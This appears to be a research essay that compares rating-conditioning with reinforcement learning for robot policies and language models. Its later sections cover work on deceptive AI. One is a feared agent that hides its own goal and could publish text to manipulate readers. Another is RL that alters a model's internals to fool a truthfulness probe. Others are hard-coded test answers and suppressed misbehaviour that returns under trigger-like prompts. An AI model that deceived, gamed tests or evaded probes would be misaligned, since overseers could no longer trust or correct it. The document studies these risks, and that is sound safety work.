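The single general model matched the RECAP-trained specialists on the laundry, espresso and box tasks, without extra training for any task. It had higher throughput than the specialists on varied laundry and boxes. Ai and colleagues then trained one version without the quality, speed and mistake labels, and another without the attempts that earlier models had made on their own. Both did worse on all the tasks, especially in throughput.

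Another experiment helps show whether developers should label bad examples or delete them. The researchers ranked their human demonstrations of T-shirt folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as they added worse data. Without labels, the extra data could make the model worse. Labels therefore let the model learn from poor demonstrations, as they did in Korbak and colleagues' experiments on toxic text.

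The labels also let the user choose whether the same network imitates slow or fast attempts, which RL specialists don't offer, and the user can strengthen the request with guidance. Conditioning doesn't limit the model to copying complete demonstrations, either. The model succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts on a large industrial robot for which the company had no laundry data. Ten experienced human operators, also trying the task on that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model used a vertical grip that suited the larger arm, whereas the people who had demonstrated folding on the smaller robot often tilted the gripper.

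#### What the labels inherited

The training data included attempts that the $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ models had made during their own RL training. Ai and colleagues describe the result as a kind of distillation, in which the general model acquires the specialists' abilities. The match with the specialists therefore shows that conditioning can reproduce behaviour learned through earlier RL, but not that it could have produced the same behaviour from the original demonstrations.

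The version trained without earlier models' attempts did worse, which supports this reading. But its training data left out both ordinary test runs and attempts from RL training, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

A model can also beat the specialists it learned from without discovering anything new. If a specialist's successful attempts vary in length, asking the model for short ones should make it faster on average than the specialist. That may explain the higher throughput on two tasks. Ai and colleagues suggest that imperfect data also helps, because it shows the model a wider range of situations. The newer model's design and much broader data could also be responsible.

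### Conditioning or RL?

Amin and colleagues call RECAP a form of RL, and *WCM* groups it with RL methods that reuse old data. *Q-VGM* (2026) instead classifies RECAP as supervised policy improvement. Both descriptions are reasonable because they refer to different parts of the method.

| Method | Where the rating comes from | New attempts during training | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
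| Steiner's proposal | People rate finished text | Not required | Imitation with labels |
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | Measured speed, human scores | Not required, but uses earlier models' attempts | Imitation with labels |
| RECAP | A value function estimates each action's advantage | In batches | Imitation with labels |
| GRPO | A scorer compares complete attempts | Before each round of updates | Good attempts become likelier, bad ones less likely |

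RECAP updates its policy by conditioning on ratings, but its value function and repeated practice come from RL. It is therefore evidence that conditioning can replace the policy-gradient step in a large practical system, but not that a developer can label a fixed set of demonstrations once and do without RL altogether.

Later projects kept the advantage label but changed the policy's training data or how the labels are assigned. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (November 2026) still adds "Advantage: positive" to the instruction, but it trains the policy only on successful attempts and uses failures only to train the value function. *CLIFT* (2026) applies advantage labels to Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model without RECAP's value function, which predicts the time left until success. It argues that this prediction does not reflect how well the robot does the job, so a quick but badly folded towel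 can get a positive label if the attempt still counts as a success. *CLIFT* instead compares each action with others that began from a similar camera view, using a reward that measures progress throughout the attempt.

### Tests against online RL

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, made the most direct comparison with an RL system that keeps updating while the robots work. They used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four involved restocking groceries, and the other four were longer jobs: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. The score is the success rate for the grocery tasks and the average over the steps for the longer jobs, with half marks for a step that needed a second try.

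| Method | Groceries | Longer jobs | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Their RL method, recorded data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Their RL method, with online updates | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Their method trains a critic that estimates the value of any proposed action, whether or not a robot has tried it, whereas RECAP only labels actions that the robots or their operators have already taken. The method with the critic then computes how a small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, and trains the policy to make that change. The target is again the exponential tilt, with the critic's estimate as the reward.

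Online RL clearly outperformed RECAP on the longer jobs, but why it did so is less certain. With recorded data only, the two approaches scored almost the same overall, and RECAP did better on tea and juice. The large gain came during four hours of online practice, when the fleet collected about 60 hours of data. The gain also depended on how the critic learned. When Wang and colleagues replaced their value-estimation method with a standard one, the online score on the longer jobs fell from 0.91 to 0.78, about the same as RECAP's. Better value estimates might therefore help RECAP too. Wang and colleagues also trained their version of RECAP as one model on all eight tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues trained a separate model for each task.

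Conditioning doesn't have to run in large batches. *SOP* (2026) describes RECAP with continual online updates, although the value function stays fixed. The robots use ordinary conditioning while they collect data, which leaves more variety in the attempts the model learns from. They switch to stronger guidance for the final tests, when only performance matters.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), whose result is less favourable to both sides, compared three ways of improving the same starting policies on five tasks, including phone packaging and stool assembly. The first was RECAP. The second was RLT, from *RL Token* (2026), in which a small policy learns online while the large robot model stays fixed. Learning online is appealing because a robot can find faster or more precise methods that no one demonstrated. The third was the project's own method, which trains the policy to imitate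 the robots' successful attempts, with the most practice on moments that resemble recent failures.

Average success was 81.0% before this training. It rose to about 85% with RLT, 86% with RECAP and 97% with the project's own method. The set-ups differed too much to rank the methods by these numbers. RLT practised on one robot, RECAP had a single round of training on recorded data, and the project's method kept learning from up to 96 robots. On phone packaging, success fell from 79.2% to 75.0% with RECAP.

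The project's method imitates successes, concentrating on moments like those before a failure. With 16 robots on phone packaging, it reached 86.7%. Sampling from the successes at random instead reached 64.2%, well below the starting policy. Failures can therefore be useful even when the model never imitates them, because they help identify the successes it most needs to learn from.

Outside groups have had to rebuild RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the official code and trained models were unavailable at the time of submission. Its comparison covers only RECAP's labelled training, without the loop, and it reports that neither method dominates. A weak result for a rebuilt version may be partly due to differences from the original.

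### How far this carries over to language-model agents

Much of the case for using RECAP on robots doesn't apply to an agent that writes code in a sandbox. A language model gives an exact probability for each token, so PPO and GRPO need no approximation. Attempts are also far easier to collect. DeepSeek-AI could run a huge number of sandboxes at once, while Physical Intelligence worked with between 300 and 960 attempts per round. The robot results are therefore little reason for a developer who can collect so many attempts to give up GRPO.

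An agent that negotiates with suppliers or handles refunds is in a position more like the robot's. Each attempt takes time, a bad one can harm somebody, and nobody can restart the conversation from the middle. The company will usually have records of very mixed quality from its staff and earlier models. RECAP beat PPO on recorded data, and $\pi_{0.7}$'s labels allowed the model to benefit from poor examples, so conditioning looks more promising here.

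The value function could be the weak point. A camera can show how much of a shirt the robot still has to fold, but a polite email may show little about whether a supplier will accept an offer. If the value function's predictions are poor, the model will learn to imitate mislabeled actions. Human labels for quality and mistakes avoid this problem, but the records still need to contain good attempts.

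A direct test would train two copies of the same language model, each with the same number of new attempts. One copy would train with GRPO. For the other, a critic would label every tool call as better or worse than usual, and the model would train on those labels after each batch. Zhong and colleagues labelled complete attempts and then ran RL, so their experiment doesn't make this comparison. Repeating the test with 500 attempts and with 500,000 would show whether conditioning has an advantage on robots mainly because robots get so little practice.

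## What a model learns that a high rating means

Two models can earn the same ratings and still behave differently where no rater can check the answer. For example, an honest doctor and a flatterer both answer most questions with warm, clear replies that raters score 5 out of 5, but if a patient asks whether a useless supplement will cure a serious illness, only the doctor will say that it won't. A model that has learned to write replies rated 5 may have learned to imitate either of them. The equivalence between conditioning and RL with a KL penalty doesn't determine which one, because both methods learn from the same ratings.

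### Several authors behind one rating

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 rated answers from three sorts of author.

| Author | Answers | Share rated 5 | Number rated 5 | Share of all 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest experts | 100 | 40% | 40 | 46% |
| Flatterers | 50 | 60% | 30 | 34% |
| Everyone else | 850 | 2% | 17 | 20% |

A model that conditions perfectly on a rating of 5 will imitate a flatterer in about a third of its answers. The ideal RL policy will do the same if a 5 earns a reward of 1, any other rating earns 0, and the KL penalty is weak. More training on the same ratings won't reduce that share, because it is the correct share for this data.

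A real network can also generalise in ways that the data doesn't determine. If experts and flatterers had answered every rated question identically, "write like an expert" and "write what raters like" would fit the data equally well and would lead to different answers only on new questions.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues say the problem arises because a developer can condition a model only on observations. If a camera guards a diamond, a developer can ask for scenes in which the camera shows the diamond, but these include scenes in which a thief has taken it and put a screen showing it in front of the lens. A rating is also an observation, and the model has to infer what produced it. A model trained on a reward for helpfulness could learn to imitate a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful.

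Prompts have the same weakness. When Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the name of the research group ARC, it wrote the introduction to a report announcing a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of how such a report would begin.

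More specific evidence of quality is consistent with fewer kinds of answers. "Three doctors checked this answer and found no errors" rules out more answers that merely flatter the reader than "5 out of 5" does, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three doctors would miss.

### Asking for more than people can do

The better the text a user asks for, the less likely it is that a person would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely exceptional people, but in 2022 they were almost certainly machines. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the texts on some subject. If half of the AI texts and a tenth of the human texts are good, AI systems wrote about 5% of the good texts. If one AI text in 100 is outstanding but only one human text in 100,000 is, AI systems wrote 91% of the outstanding texts.

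Imitating an AI becomes dangerous if that AI is hostile to people. Suppose someone asks the model for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated a year from now. People are unlikely to finish one that quickly, so the most likely author may be a deceptive AI that published the document to manipulate its readers. Even a model that isn't very capable could give bad advice this way, as would a human researcher sincerely imitating such an AI.

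*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers adding conditions that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories. These conditions can't rule out the possibility that a hostile AI already exists and can fake any evidence. If the model gives that possibility a one-in-a-million chance, and the requested event has a one-in-ten-million chance of happening in any other way, the AI is the more likely explanation by ten to one.

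The paper's fallback is to ask for less. A developer would make increasingly demanding requests, measure the quality of the output, and stop when it no longer improved. Rating labels suit this plan because the user can choose the level, while RL pushes for more reward. But a careless user can request a rating far above any the model has seen, which makes labels riskier than RL for such a user. Even with careful use, Hubinger and colleagues expect conditioning to be safe only up to what some conceivable group of people could achieve.

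They have little direct evidence. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ended an article on the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it, and they acknowledge that its fine-tuning may have encouraged this. In most of the language-model experiments on rating-conditioning, however, the rated answers came wholly or partly from the model being trained, so even a modest request is a request for an AI's work, and the uncertainty is about what sort of AI it is.

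### A predictor or an agent

Choosing a safe condition helps only if the trained model is still a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues call the view that RLHF produces a predictor whose condition comes from the reward the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", and consider it plausible but uncertain. They fear that RLHF could instead produce an agent that pursues its own objective and may hide it. Changing the condition would not make such an agent safe.

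They describe two ways that RL could produce such an agent. First, a base model needs some machinery for planning towards goals, because it has to predict text written by people who plan. RL on a narrow task might preserve that machinery, discard much of the rest, and lead the model to use it to choose its own output. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, or adding a KL penalty, should make this less likely. Second, the right kind of helpful assistant might take a great deal of information to describe, so training might more easily find an agent with a simple goal that works out what raters want and supplies it.

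Rating-conditioning is only partly protected. A prompt states its condition in words, but a label such as "5" has no meaning until training gives it one, which the network has to store in its parameters, as an RL policy does. But a model trained on labelled answers still has to predict bad and mediocre ones, so it can't discard as much of what it learned in pretraining as an RL policy can. Hubinger and colleagues see no particular reason to expect supervised training on labels to preserve a base model's safety if the labelled data differs greatly from the pretraining text.

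### Jozdien and Christiano

Jozdien, a writer on AI alignment, and Paul Christiano discussed in 2023 whether conditioning is safer than RLHF. Jozdien argued that a base model's output is weighted by what normally happens in the world, so unless the condition is extreme, users can expect it to be about as safe as ordinary events and people. In Jozdien's view, RLHF changes the model's picture of the world. Training a model to make conversations politer trains it to predict a world like ours except that people are nicer, which affects everything the model associates with politeness in ways that are hard to predict.

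Jozdien also argued that RLHF concentrates a model's abilities on imitating agents, since developers mostly use it to train assistants, and that agency tends to come with a drive for self-preservation. Jozdien was not very confident in this and agreed that both points also apply to supervised fine-tuning, but worried more about RLHF because developers would probably scale it up much further.

Christiano couldn't see which safety property a model loses when it switches from predicting internet text to predicting human demonstrators. He pointed out that a base model also needs conditioning to be useful. He thought conditioning on text by a future AI, or on whatever action leads to a desired consequence, was "radically less safe" than imitating demonstrations recorded in a laboratory. Under either method, the model produces actions expected to have certain effects. He asked for direct evidence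 that the side effects of fine-tuning could be catastrophic, or at least an argument explaining how they could be.

He did accept one simple reason to think imitation is safer. An imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, while a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward. This is close to the warning he gave in Toronto in 2026. The argument supports imitating careful people more than it supports rating-conditioning, which imitates whatever earned the rating, including fakes.

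Sam Marks made a similar point about agency. Suppose a developer samples from a base model, writes "GOOD" before the best outputs, retrains the model on them and asks it for "GOOD" text. The base model probably produced its best outputs when it happened to imitate a capable, goal-directed character. The retrained model would then imitate that sort of character as much as an RL policy would. Another participant noted that, in Anthropic's tests, large base models had shown much the same worrying behaviour as RLHF models.

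Another commenter gave the most specific answer to Christiano's request for a mechanism. The commenter argued that next-token training penalises any departure from the true probabilities, so a hidden goal that changed the output would show up as prediction error, while RL has no such check. If RL rewards a model whenever a probe, a program that reads the network's internal activity, classifies its statement as truthful, training may alter that activity to fool the probe. A second model trained only to copy the first one's text would not be under the same pressure to distort its internal activity. The commenter had earlier described a misaligned fine-tuned model as "fighting" its users, which Christiano thought anthropomorphic. When a different participant objected that nobody knows what an instruction-tuned model optimises for, Christiano replied that we know what training optimised both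 kinds of model for, but not what either kind is itself optimising.

The probe example identifies a real difference, but that difference matters only when the reward depends on the model's internals. Prediction error also checks a conditioned model only in situations found in the training data, so a goal that changes behaviour only in new situations would not increase the model's error during training.

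### What a low label leaves behind

Rating-conditioning has a safety problem that RL lacks, because it teaches the model to produce bad text on request. Penalising insults in RL makes them less likely on the training prompts, whereas rating-conditioning trains the model to write them when given a low rating. Luo and colleagues' model, for example, solved far fewer mathematics problems when a very negative review came before the question.

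A developer can stop users from typing the tag itself, but a conversation can suggest a label without containing it. If no label is present, an ideal model averages over the labels $c$ that might belong to the prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose half of the low-rated replies in the data are insulting and none of the high-rated ones are. If an angry thread makes a low rating 40% likely, a model given no label will insult the reader in 20% of its replies. An ideal model given the high label would never insult the reader. In a real network, the angry thread may still affect the reply even when the high label is supplied.

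Filtering removes the low-rated examples from the training data, so no label can prompt the model to reproduce them. It can also leave the model badly prepared for what it missed. Maini and colleagues found that their most heavily filtered model was the easiest to corrupt by later fine-tuning. Whether to filter or label low-rated text probably depends on what the text contains. Filtering should help a great deal with instructions for making a weapon, because a model can't easily reconstruct them. It should help less with rudeness, which a model can pick up from the novels and arguments that remain, and which a comment moderation tool needs to recognise.

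### Naming the fault in the training prompt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use a similar separation to prevent unwanted behaviour in ordinary use. They put a short instruction requesting the behaviour before the training examples that show it, then leave the instruction out when they run the model. In one test they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

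Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the next-token penalty is 4.6 nats, and training can reduce it by making Spanish more likely in every context. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the penalty is only 0.05 nats, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish.

The method also works on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. For instance, models fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express hostility to people. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general bad behaviour for three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow fault. A control prompt that was worded like an effective one but didn't mention the fault did not help. The meaning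 of the instruction therefore matters, not just the difference between the training and test prompts.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still learn something useful from the faulty examples. They trained a small Qwen base model entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had presumably learned to follow the format and write valid code without learning to hard-code answers.

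Rating labels require someone to judge each example, but a developer can put the same inoculation prompt before all of them. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the trained tasks when they used inoculation prompts with clean data, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions. The developer has to know the fault in advance, and a small change in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much better at preventing a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Two of the six models in the study also became more likely to misbehave when told to.

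Both papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Anthropic has since reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in its production RL, and has begun using it to train Claude. Conditioning on a description of the fault can therefore make RL safer without replacing it.

#### Leaks from behind the prompt

Inoculated behaviour remains in the model, and the prompts that trigger it are hard to predict. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could still bring out broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports the same problem with two other remedies, mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. In all three cases, the model could look safe in standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembled its training context. A tester who hasn't seen the training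 data is unlikely to guess which prompts will do this.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) is especially relevant to rating labels because it tied bad behaviour to an invented quarantine token. The behaviour came back under prompts that never used the token, such as one saying the assistant was in "quarantine mode", so blocking the token would have been poor protection. Negating the original prompt, or replacing the token with ordinary English words, often brought the behaviour back too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

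This may happen because the network represents the prompts in similar ways. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which recovered more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. If this holds generally, developers who know the inoculation prompt could search for dangerous cues by measuring similarity to it instead of guessing phrases.

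Two other projects try to reduce the leaks. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompts with adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. It also found that many inoculation prompts failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, perhaps because the model refused. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculates only part of the data, so that fewer prompts act as triggers. Some leakage remained, and in the tests on harmful advice the worst tended to come from prompts with the same structure as the inoculation prompt.

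### Selecting a character

Recent work on personas gives some support to the idea that a high rating selects an author. Under the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues, as summarised in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, with no ratings and no assistant, and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the assistant. Training on highly rated answers may similarly pass on traits of their writers beyond those that earned the rating.

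*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken the same traits in the finished assistant. The paper concludes that later training mostly adjusts how strongly a persona appears, and that most of the suppression happens during DPO. This fits the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, but it doesn't show that long RL runs on checkable tasks also only select among personas the model already has. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied became more responsive to beliefs about the grader as RL went on, so such training could be building something new.

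Selection may also be unsafe, whether it comes from a label or a reward. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values that nobody intended.

### Feedback on how a model generalises

Steiner expected models that can take feedback on how they generalise to bring progress on the problems that RLHF and conditioning share. Giving a flattering answer a low rating corrects that answer and perhaps others like it. Feedback on generalisation would be more like telling the model, "I rated those answers highly because they were accurate, so don't copy their tone." Such feedback should change the model's replies to questions whose answers nobody has rated.

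Steiner thought this capability would fit RLHF better than conditioning. A conditioned model is trained to reproduce the process that generated its training text. If all of that text shares a fault, a model that acts on feedback about the fault must write something the original writers would not have written, and next-token training on their text penalizes that. An RL policy can move away from the text whenever the gain in reward exceeds the KL penalty.

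Inoculation prompting is a partial counterexample. It changes how a model generalises by rewording the training prompts, and works with ordinary next-token training. But it mainly stops a fault in new training data from spreading, and leaves the model's general behaviour close to what it was before. If the model already flattered patients, an instruction that names flattery would not by itself teach it to be as frank as the honest doctor. The model would need frank answers to imitate or a reward for producing them, and either way someone would have to recognise a frank answer and rate it highly.
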